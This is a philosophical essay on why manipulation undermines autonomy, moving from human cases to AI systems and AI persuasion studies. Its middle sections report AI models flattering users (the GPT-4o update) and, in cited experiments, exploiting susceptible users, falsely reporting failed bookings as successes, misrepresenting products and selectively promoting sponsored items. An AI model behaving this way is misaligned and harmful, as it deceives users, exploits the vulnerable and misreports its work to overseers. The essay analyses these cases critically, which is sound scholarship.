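In Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, both the manipulator and the victim help explain why manipulation is wrong. In his view, a manipulator uses a person's own rational faculties to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Kant held that it is wrong to treat people merely as means, and Renzo regards manipulation as a special way of doing this because it uses the capacity that makes someone an agent. The company needs Nora's judgment, whereas a thief who knocks her out and takes her purse does not.

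Renzo's account also covers manipulation for the target's own good. Irving may want only what Tonya wants, but Renzo holds that Irving still imposes an end on her, namely that she achieve her goal. Irving does not leave her free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

Renzo both makes Nora respond badly to her reasons and uses her deliberation for his own ends. A fever or a misprint can do the first, but only another agent can do the second. Neither is enough on its own for manipulation. A friend who gives Nora muddled advice may impair her reasoning without exploiting it, and an honest estate agent may profit from her reasoning while leaving it intact.

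Renzo therefore has good reason to treat the combination as the wrong, but only its second part distinguishes the company from a fever.

### Manipulation as causing mistakes

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle observed that people who would never rob or assault their friends often manipulate them. He defined manipulation as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the manipulator's own ideals. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits this definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

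On Noggle's 1996 definition, the manipulator's fault can differ even when the victim's loss is the same. Suppose a grandfather sincerely believes that the neighbours are dangerous and frightens his grandson about them. He is not manipulating the boy, because he thinks fear is the right response. If he knew the neighbours were harmless, he would be manipulating him. In both cases, the boy is just as frightened and just as unable to judge the neighbours fairly.

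Noggle's 2025 book focuses on the mistakes that manipulation induces. Trickery gives a person a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. Pressure gets her to act against her better judgment, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop the nagging. On this view, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation, Noggle mentions the worry that his account may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

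That worry seems serious, because dreams and misprints also cause mistakes, and nobody feels violated by a misprint. If manipulation were bad only because of the mistakes it causes, a false figure that the company planted would be no worse than one that a printer introduced by accident. Noggle could add that causing a mistake on purpose is worse. That is plausible, but it concerns the company's behavior rather than Nora's mistake.

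### Is there a special wrong at all?

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong simply because of what it does to someone's reasoning. In her abstract, reprinted in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she also rejects the idea that it is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously. She holds that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference.

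*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) discusses Gibert's examples of manipulation. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will be willing to pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts her opponent into making risky plays. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Gibert thinks these tactics make the targets reason worse without wronging them.

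Parmer defends the view that manipulation is wrong unless something justifies or exempts it. To the objection that manipulative tactics are acceptable in competition, he replies that many of them are morally controversial, and that the conventions of competition can explain why some are acceptable. Nobody owes a hostage taker an apology for manipulating him, but the same is true of locking him up, even though locking people up is normally wrong.

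These replies work well for the basketball player and the negotiator. They are less convincing for the saleswoman. Her customer hasn't committed a crime or clearly agreed to a contest, yet it is hard to object to the order in which she shows him clothes.

Gibert also has to say which rights wrongful manipulators infringe. In one case, Molly and her friend Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert suggests that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert offers no general theory of such rights. He also thinks she needs to explain why people so often complain about manipulation if the manipulation itself is never what is wrong.

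The charge of being ad hoc seems too harsh in Tom's case, since there are independent reasons to believe in a right not to be misled. The charge is more serious when the manipulation is open. A mother who makes her daughter feel guilty by reminding her of the sacrifices she made as a parent may neither mislead nor threaten her. A right not to have others exploit one's affection would cover this case, but that right looks very much like a right against manipulation.

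Renzo rejects Gibert's view too. According to the journal Free & Equal (2025), he defends a new version of the claim that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. The basketball player is also a problem for his view, because she turns her opponent's judgment to her own ends. Renzo would need something like Parmer's appeal to conventions to explain why this is permissible.

If Gibert is right, the wrong of manipulation does not depend on a loss of autonomy. But she allows that rights against interference may be grounded in the capacity for autonomous action. Nora's capacity for autonomous action could then explain why she has the right that the company infringed, even if the infringement did not make her less autonomous. Klenk's account had a similar result.

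### Harmless manipulation

Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that manipulation is not typically bad. He thinks the idea of manipulation involves a metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism, and that this metaphor fits some influences better than others. In his view, manipulation seems bad only because people think of extreme cases. A host who steers the conversation toward gardening to help a shy guest relax may be manipulating her, but few people would object.

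In the more recent *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no wrong-making feature is present in every case of manipulation, so manipulation is not pro tanto wrong. Some manipulation involves no deception, some no exploitation and some no disrespect for autonomy. This argument is incomplete, because every case might still have some wrong-making feature, even if it isn't always the same one. To rule that out, Cohen needs a case with no such feature, and the shy guest case seems to be one.

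He also argues that manipulation is too important as a "social lubricant" to be pro tanto bad. This is less convincing, because something can be unavoidable and still bad in itself, as pain can be in dental treatment. The disagreement is also partly about words, because the more influences we call manipulation, the less surprising it is that many of them are harmless.

Still, Cohen's examples are a good reason not to condemn the company merely for intentionally influencing Nora by non-rational means, since the host did that too. A critic has to point to something more specific, such as the hired friend's pretence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the manipulator and the target. People expect more honesty from a friend than from an advertiser,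 which would explain why a false friend seems worse than an advertisement that has the same effect.

### One campaign, two targets

Suppose the company runs the same campaign on Nora and her colleague Priya, with the same articles and the same paid friend. Nora moves to the coast, and Priya never considers moving. Many people would probably think that Nora has a further complaint beyond the one she shares with Priya. But the company treated them the same way, so if everything bad about its influence lay in its conduct, their complaints would be the same.

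Part of Nora's further complaint may be about harm. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a reason to expect harm: manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with the choices of outsiders, who are likely to know less about those lives. But suppose that living by the sea suits Nora perfectly.

Nora may also have lost self-control, if the campaign made her desire hard to examine or revise. That would be a loss of autonomy separate from the company's bad behaviour. But a fever could have made her desire just as hard to revise, so this loss doesn't show that designed influence undermines autonomy more than impersonal causes do.

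But Nora lives where she does because the company wanted her to, which isn't true of Priya or of a woman who moved after a fever. The company targeted Priya in the same way, so its bad behaviour can't be what sets Nora apart. The difference also doesn't depend on anyone being to blame. If a man too ill to understand what he was doing had run the campaign, Nora might forgive him completely and still mind that her life had followed his plan.

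Someone could reply that, apart from harm and self-control, Nora has lost nothing that Priya has kept. On this view, designed influence is especially bad only because of the designer's conduct, and Nora seems worse off only because we find it hard to imagine a manipulation that did her no harm. This view is consistent, and the case against it rests mainly on a judgment about examples like this one.

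It seems more plausible that Nora has lost some independence from others, and that this matters at least a little. But most of her anger may be about the company's conduct, since Priya, whose life the campaign did not change, might be nearly as angry.

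## Who is the designer when an AI system learns to influence people?

People at the property company planned Nora's campaign. Suppose the company had bought software instead. The software sends thousands of different messages to lawyers, records who looks at a house, and sends more of the messages that worked. In the first week it happens to send some on Sunday evenings. About 1 percent of lawyers respond to a weekday message and 3 percent to a Sunday one, so the software shifts its messages toward Sundays, and soon almost all of them arrive when people are dreading work. Nora gets one every week and comes to want a house by the sea.

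Nobody at the company thought of using dread, and nobody knows that the software is using it. The first Sunday messages were as accidental as the fever, but the software repeated them because of their effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm, which tries out content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever raises purchases, votes or time on a platform. Such an algorithm could well end up using methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

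An optimized system's outputs are selected or trained, through repeated feedback, to raise some measured result. Its influence depends on a target, as a designer's does. If the company had sold ski lodges, feedback would have selected different messages. But the target is only a number, such as how many houses people view, which can rise without anyone wanting Nora to have a particular desire or knowing how she came to have it.

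### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains a model by giving it prompts, rating its responses, and adjusting it so that highly rated responses become more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including correctness, safety, and whether users like the response. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

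The new model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI does not seem to have wanted any of this. Its guidelines for model behavior discourage flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The quick withdrawal supports OpenAI's account, although a company has an obvious motive to describe its failures as accidents.

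Still, users' approval selected the flattery twice, so it wasn't an accident in the way a fever is. This happened first through the buttons during training, and again in a trial before launch, when a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company's launch checks included no test for flattery. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It had chosen to reward approval and users had given it, but neither had chosen the flattery.

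If OpenAI had kept the update after that Sunday because flattered people used ChatGPT more, the flattery would have become part of a plan, like the old pension form that Nora's firm kept because it saved money.

### Training that finds the susceptible

Approval can also select for influence that works on only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training. They used other language models to play its users, with about 128,000 opening situations. Training repeated three steps:

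1. The model talked to a batch of simulated users.
2. The simulated users' ratings, from 1 to 10, gave each conversation a score.
3. The researchers trained the model toward the top sixteenth of the conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged people who wanted to drink, gamble or steal, and it agreed with extreme political views. When people asked for advice about a risky activity, it left out the dangers. In another task it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

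In the first versions, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only some users did. Even when these users made up only 2 percent, the model learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else sound advice. It could tell them apart by background notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result did not depend on those descriptions. Nobody had told the model to look for gullible people, but treating the two groups differently earned it the highest ratings from both.

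Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the manipulation, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then tried subtler ways to talk people out of booking instead of lying. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found nothing unusual about the trained models.

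These users were simulated, and the researchers concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience afterwards. The study doesn't show how many real people would reward such a chatbot, but it would be surprising if nobody did, and the model needed only a few.

Later work suggests the result depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on versions of three of these tasks, with half of the users susceptible. In the therapy task, larger models exploited susceptible users less than smaller ones did (rank correlation with size: −0.84). In general advice and political questions, larger models exploited these users more (0.81 and 0.72). Telling the model it was a therapist seems to have made the larger models more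 careful, while users who wrote as if they wanted validation gave those models a cue to exploit. Safety training also mattered, because two mid-sized models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest models with it. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the much larger models most people use.

The property company took two years to find out what would influence Nora. A model trained in this way could adapt to her from a few lines about her character, even if no one at the company had heard of her.

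### Does manipulation need an intention?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system that learns to influence people manipulates them. Marcia Baron imagines someone apologizing for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realizing it. The apology sounds odd, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, use it to explain why many philosophers think a manipulator must at least be capable of acting intentionally. If these philosophers are right and software can't have intentions, then software can only be a human manipulator's tool. It might make that person's manipulation more effective, but it couldn't manipulate anyone by itself, and nobody would have manipulated the people GPT-4o flattered.

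One could instead drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Klenk does this when he considers manipulation from the victim's side. He imagines that Iago turns out to be a machine, and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would still be wrong with them. On his account, people can be manipulated by technology that has no intentions, as long as an injustice explains what those people do. This seems right about Othello's state of mind, but we still need to know why the machine's influence is an injustice when a bad dream's is not.

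The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes intermediate positions. Pepp and colleagues hold that technology can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls its influence "manipulation-like". These descriptions don't attribute a mind to software, but they leave open whether this looser kind of manipulation does the same damage to autonomy as the strict kind.

Another approach extends Klenk's idea that manipulation is a kind of negligence. The system itself may be negligent, since it can choose outputs because they work, whether or not they reveal reasons to anyone. This describes the Sunday messages well. Or the designer may be negligent, in which case OpenAI might have manipulated its users by failing to check for flattery, though it never meant to flatter them. This is a plausible account of what OpenAI did wrong, but it is less useful for deciding what happened to the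 users. If a second company had taken every reasonable precaution and still released an identical model, its users would have been flattered just as much.

Researchers can measure much of this without settling what the word means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, Britain and India that separately measured how often a model uses manipulative methods and how much it changes what people believe and do.

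### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, tried to describe AI manipulation in terms that engineers could test. They identify four elements:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people in some way would raise the system's reward in training.
- **Intent.** The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
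- **Covertness.** People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Each element raises a problem. A system may have an incentive that its training never leads it to act on. Covertness is a matter of degree, since hardly anyone understands how a recommendation system works. To measure harm, we need to know how people would have changed without the system, and whether that would have been better. Dropping the harm element doesn't help, because a program that orders mathematics exercises also has an incentive to change what students believe, and people use it for that purpose.

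Intent in this sense does not require a conscious mind. Drawing on work by Kenton and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues suggest testing for it by changing how people respond and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The Sunday software would pass, because if lawyers began to ignore their phones on Sundays, it would soon switch to another time. A message that a faulty clock happened to send on Sundays would stop having an effect. Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate a systematic pattern from such a fluke.

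When Williams and colleagues gave their trained model a private space to reason in, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes while proposing to deceive that user. A person who wrote such notes would clearly intend to manipulate. The notes are weak evidence of a model's intent, though, because other research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

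The adaptation test is more promising, but its result depends on whether we test the chatbot alone or the process that produces it. A chatbot whose training has finished may repeat a flattering phrase long after people have tired of it, while the company's next round of training would remove the phrase. In that case, only the whole process of training, release and retraining adapts. That process adapts to millions of people collectively, so it could correct for a general change in taste without responding when one person stopped being flattered.

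### The robotic tutor

Adaptation of this kind is close to what Yaffe calls tracking, in which deviations from a result would be corrected. His main examples are human captors, but he also discusses a robotic tutor. De Marco and Cyr report that he uses the tutor to make clear that tracking often comes with an intention but doesn't have to.

A machine could teach a child to respect authority by comparing her answers with a stored pattern and, whenever they drift, repeating a lesson or trying a different one. The machine has no wishes about the child, but it leaves her as few ways of growing up differently as an equally skilled human teacher would. If manipulation takes away freedom by making fewer lives available, as Yaffe thinks, the machine's lack of intentions makes no difference.

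Someone presumably chose the pattern, and that person's will may be the one that rules the child. But suppose a clerk loaded the wrong file, and the tutor is now producing a character that nobody wanted. The tracking is as tight as before, and the child has just as little room to turn out differently. On Garnett's account, however, she is no longer subject to a foreign will, because nobody intends her to become what she is becoming.

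Like the tutor with the wrong file, an optimized system can influence people in ways its designer didn't intend. OpenAI meant to make its model more helpful, but the ratings it used favoured something else.

### Four systems and one desire

Suppose Nora comes to want to live by the sea after months of using one of four systems. The first is a feed that shows her friends' posts in date order. The second is a feed tuned to keep her watching. The third is a chatbot trained on users' approval, and the fourth is a chatbot that the property company has told to sell coastal houses.

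| System | Does its operator intend her to want the sea? | What does it track? | Is her wish subject to the operator's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ordered by date | No | Nothing | No |
| Feed tuned for engagement | No | How long she watches | No, though her time may be |
| Chatbot trained on approval | No | Whether users approve | Hardly at all |
| Chatbot told to sell | Yes | Progress toward a sale | Yes, if she would reject the company's intention |

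The date-ordered feed is like the fishing town. If four friends happen to post beach photographs in one week, the feed shows them, just as it would have shown photographs of mountains.

With the engagement feed, the answer depends on which result we ask about. The operator wants Nora to keep watching, and the feed corrects for anything that makes her stop. If she would reject being kept on her phone until midnight by such methods, then on Garnett's account she is subject to the operator's will in how she spends her evenings. But the feed does not aim to make her want to live by the sea. If beach videos began to bore her, it would switch to mountains. Her wish to live by the sea, which leads her to move, is a by-product of the effort to hold her attention.

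A more powerful feed might have a reason to strengthen that wish. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommendation system can have an incentive to make people more predictable, because predictable people are easier to keep engaged. Nora is easier to keep engaged if she cares only about the sea than if she has twenty passing interests. Such a feed would respond to how narrow her interests are, and any other obsession would serve equally well. Its developers could hardly claim to be surprised, since the danger is well known. For instance, *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which describes a way to train systems on simulated engagement, acknowledges that others could use such methods to encourage addictive behaviour.

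The approval-trained chatbot is a stranger case because the direction comes from Nora herself. Suppose she asks it about leaving the law on a bad Tuesday, when she is slightly inclined to go. It tells her that she is brave, and she becomes almost certain. If she had asked on Thursday, after winning a case, it would have praised her for staying. Her mood on the day she asks decides where she ends up, not someone else's aim, and moods are impersonal causes. She keeps nearly all her independence from others, but she is worse at governing herself, because she went to the chatbot to test an impulse and it made the impulse stronger. Ernie, by contrast, has excellent self-control, but his life follows Diana's plan.

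A chatbot that learns from approval doesn't always follow its user's wishes. The model that talked people out of booking trips worked against what they wanted, because abandoned trips produced fewer complaints than failed bookings. If it had talked Nora out of a weekend at the coast, it would have steered her away from her own aim, although nobody had an interest in keeping her at home.

Only the selling chatbot has an operator who wants her to want this particular thing, and it can answer each of her doubts as she raises them. The operator still may not know what methods the chatbot uses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use.

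Selection by customers can also favour dishonest methods. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two language models write sales pitches for real products and trained them on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. One model's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, and the other's from 0.9 to as much as 1.4 percent. These increases are small, but various kinds of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across sales, elections and social media, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In a test with real people, 56 percent of choices favoured the first model's pitches from after training over those from before.

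This creates a difficulty for Garnett's test, which depends on whether Nora would reject the company's intention to get her to buy *by certain means*. If the chatbot invents a story about a rival buyer, the company never intended that means. It would be absurd if the company's ignorance made its will any less foreign to her. The best solution is to describe the company's actual intention, which was to sell her a house by whatever method the chatbot found effective. Nora might accept a sales chatbot that gives her facts and answers questions, but few people would accept one that may use any method that works.

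Intention can also exist without tracking. If the company's chatbot recites the same paragraph whatever Nora says, the company still intends her to buy, but nothing adjusts to overcome her doubts.

So an optimized system may have a designer for some of its effects but not others. For example, the feed's operator is the designer of Nora's late nights but not of her love of the sea.

### What European law prohibits

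The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the system also appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

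Because an effect is enough to trigger the ban, a company can't escape it just by showing that it had a different objective. But the word "purposefully" seems to make intention matter again. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a draft of the Act, proposes interpreting the word using Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent. A technique would then be purposeful if it were part of a systematic pattern in the system's behaviour rather than occurring by chance. The paper also warns against relying too heavily on covertness, a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

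The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take a similar approach. Under them, the ban can apply even if a system picks up manipulative techniques in training, for instance by exploiting human feedback, without its provider intending this. Under the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm either. A chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained could therefore fall under the ban if it persuaded real people to go back to drinking.

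The requirement of significant harm leaves out much of what Nora might complain about. Suppose the selling chatbot deceives her into buying a house by the sea, the price is fair, and she is happy there for the rest of her life. The company intended the result, the chatbot tracked it, and she would have rejected the method if she had known. But the ban would not apply unless the purchase harmed her or someone else, or was likely to.

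## Can influence that works through true reasons still undermine autonomy?

Suppose the chatbot that sells coastal houses tells Nora only true things that bear on whether she would be happy by the sea, but chooses them so that she will want to move. She thinks each one over and draws the conclusion they support, so nobody has bypassed her reason. Even Gorin's presidential candidate, who quoted the Bible to seem devout, gave voters a false picture of himself, but the chatbot doesn't need to give Nora a false picture of itself. If Nora still loses some autonomy, it must be because someone else controls which reasons she hears.

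### Anna and Bob

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob doubt her position, and she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, which has five conditions:

1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of a thesis.
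2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

The property company fails the second condition if it would sell Nora a house whether or not the move was good for her. Breakey allows that arguments that miss a condition may still be wrong for the same reasons. It would be odd if the company's indifference to the truth made its conduct better than Anna's.

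According to Breakey, Anna disrespects Bob's autonomy in three ways. He hasn't consented to her strategy, which would stop working if she announced it. She substitutes her judgment of the evidence for his. And he will make later choices based on a belief she selected for him. Bob's belief is also fragile, because he has never heard the case against it and may drop it when he does.

The first two complaints would apply even if Anna failed to persuade Bob. The other two describe an effect on Bob, but a printing error that left a chapter out of his biology textbook would leave him no better off. To find out whether a selector does more damage than a printing error, we need to compare selection with chance.

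### Five reasons out of ten

Suppose exactly ten facts bear on whether the move would suit Nora. Five count in favour, such as her love of quiet, and five count against, such as the distance from her friends. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the move would suit her, and each fact against halves them. The facts are independent, so their effects multiply. If she starts at even odds and learns all ten, she ends at even odds.

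The chatbot tells her only the five favourable ones. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds double five times, to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. Now suppose she learns five of the ten at random, perhaps from scattered conversations. There are 252 ways to draw five considerations from ten:

| Favourable ones among the five | Number of draws | Her odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 32 to 1 |
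| 4 | 25 | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 to 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 32 |

Every random draw misleads her at least a little, but almost four in five leave her odds no further than 2 to 1 either way. Only one draw in 252 leaves them at 32 to 1 in favour. The chatbot can produce those odds every time, and if the company sold city flats, it could just as easily produce odds of 32 to 1 against.

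In the one unlucky draw, Nora has the same evidence and the same confidence as the chatbot would have given her, so at that moment she governs herself equally well or badly in both cases. But she can recover more easily from the unlucky draw. Only unfavourable considerations are left, so the next one she learns will lower her odds to 16 to 1, and the one after that to 8 to 1. Asking the chatbot for more information won't correct her belief, because it will repeat itself or, if there are more than ten considerations, find another favourable one.

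Treating impersonal causes as random draws makes them look less biased than they can be, though. If Nora asks people in a seaside town whether they like living there, most will say yes, because those who hated it have left. Nobody arranged this to persuade her, but it filters the evidence as reliably as a salesman would, and asking more residents won't correct the bias. Like a powerful gene, this bias can weaken her self-control even though nobody intended it.

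Anna could object that the calculation assumes the considerations she omitted deserve some weight, when she thinks they deserve none. If she is right, Bob ends up with a more accurate belief than he would have reached from all the evidence. Breakey replies that people tend to overrate their own judgment, and that by hiding the evidence Anna loses the chance for Bob to correct her. This is a good reason for her to be less confident. But if she is right, Bob's loss must be a loss of independence, since she has improved the belief he acts on.

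### Doesn't every advocate do this?

Nora has spent her career presenting one side of a case. If choosing which true reasons people hear undermines their autonomy, then barristers, campaigners and shop assistants seem to undermine it routinely.

The fifth condition is Breakey's answer. Jurors know that rules keep some evidence from them. Customers expect a salesperson to praise the goods, and nobody in a bitter quarrel expects help from the other side. Listeners who know this can look elsewhere for the rest of the story. A speaker who is short of time may also lead with her strongest points, although this excuse doesn't apply in a long conversation. Cases are harder when expectations conflict, as when you need a car and your best friend sells them.

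This answer seems right, but knowing that someone is selecting the evidence is only part of what a listener needs. Suppose each of the ten considerations has a two in three chance of being favourable if the move would suit Nora, and a one in three chance if it wouldn't. (This is why each one doubles or halves the odds.) What she should conclude from five favourable points depends on what she knows about the chatbot:

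- If she thinks they are a fair sample, her odds should be 32 to 1.
- If she knows that it gives five favourable points whenever it can find five, her odds should be about 4.3 to 1, or 81 percent. It could find five 92 percent of the time if the move would suit her, and 21 percent of the time if it wouldn't.
- If she knows that it mentions every favourable point there is, the five it left out must be unfavourable, and her odds should be even.

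If there were a hundred considerations instead of ten, the chatbot could almost certainly find five favourable ones either way, so hearing them should hardly affect Nora's view. An advocate's five best points are weaker evidence when it has more to choose from. A juror also hears from the other side, and Nora knows roughly what an estate agent might be leaving out. She has much less idea what a chatbot with an enormous stock of facts might be leaving out.

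### What makes AI models persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that AI persuades people largely through facts, or claims that look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale.

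The researchers told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Extra training for persuasion could add more. In one method, a second model picked, from at least 12 possible replies, the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. This made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

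Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using facts, only 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

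*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. On political issues, AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers did.

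### How much of the effect runs through claims?

In the 2025 study, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and 75 percent among models that had gone through their developers' own training. In the 2026 study, the figure was 89 percent across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. These percentages describe differences between groups, not how much of any one person's change of mind the claims produced.

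One of the 2026 experiments tested this more directly by making AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its effect fell from roughly 14 points to 10, no better than that of debaters who had trained against it. So about 30 percent of the effect depended on the extra volume, though the slower pace also gave people more time to think between messages.

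A model that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes has room to include the other side, so lack of space doesn't excuse leaving it out. Listeners also can't easily check that many claims. Their sense that the model had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Some effects lasted, but they became much smaller. In the 2025 study, about 40 percent of the change remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

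### True claims for a false conclusion

These models were free to say false things, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of selecting true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

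When GPT-4o argued for the theory without restrictions, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose by 4.6 points, although only about 6 percent of its claims were now clearly false. GPT-4o could mislead by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points.

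The limit weakened the case for the theories much more than the case against them, which still lowered belief by 11 points. This is partly because in about 15 percent of conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Most true considerations about a false theory presumably count against it, so someone selecting truths to support it has less to choose from. Nora's question about the sea has good points on both sides, which gives a selector much more to choose from.

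People who had been given bad evidence could also still change their minds in response to better evidence. In the experiments where the model was free to lie, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and belief fell below where it had started.

### Books, investments and supplements

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a choice closer to Nora's. They asked 2,012 American readers to pick an e-book from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which was secretly sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 percent of readers who used an ordinary search page that put those books at the top, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot told to promote them.

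The chatbot rarely invented facts outright. It wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, and it hedged its praise of the others or described them flatly. The hedged praise and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book. The chatbot also embellished and used glowing language, so this isn't a pure case of influence through true reasons, but it shows that a seller can steer people largely by what it leaves out.

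Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most readers who had kept their book the first time kept it again, as Nora might keep her house.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 10,101 people considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the effect of AI varied across these topics. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics for a hidden goal. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructed not to deceive. A third read cards that also favoured one side. Comparing the conversations with the cards therefore measures what a conversation adds to selected evidence.

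On policy, both models changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the models. This was despite 30.3 percent of the first model's replies containing manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Both models were also better than the cards at changing how people would invest. On supplements, the model told not to deceive was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned toward. So a model may not need guilt or fear to move people's political views, but its success in politics is a poor guide to how well it persuades people on other topics.

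### When people know about the selection

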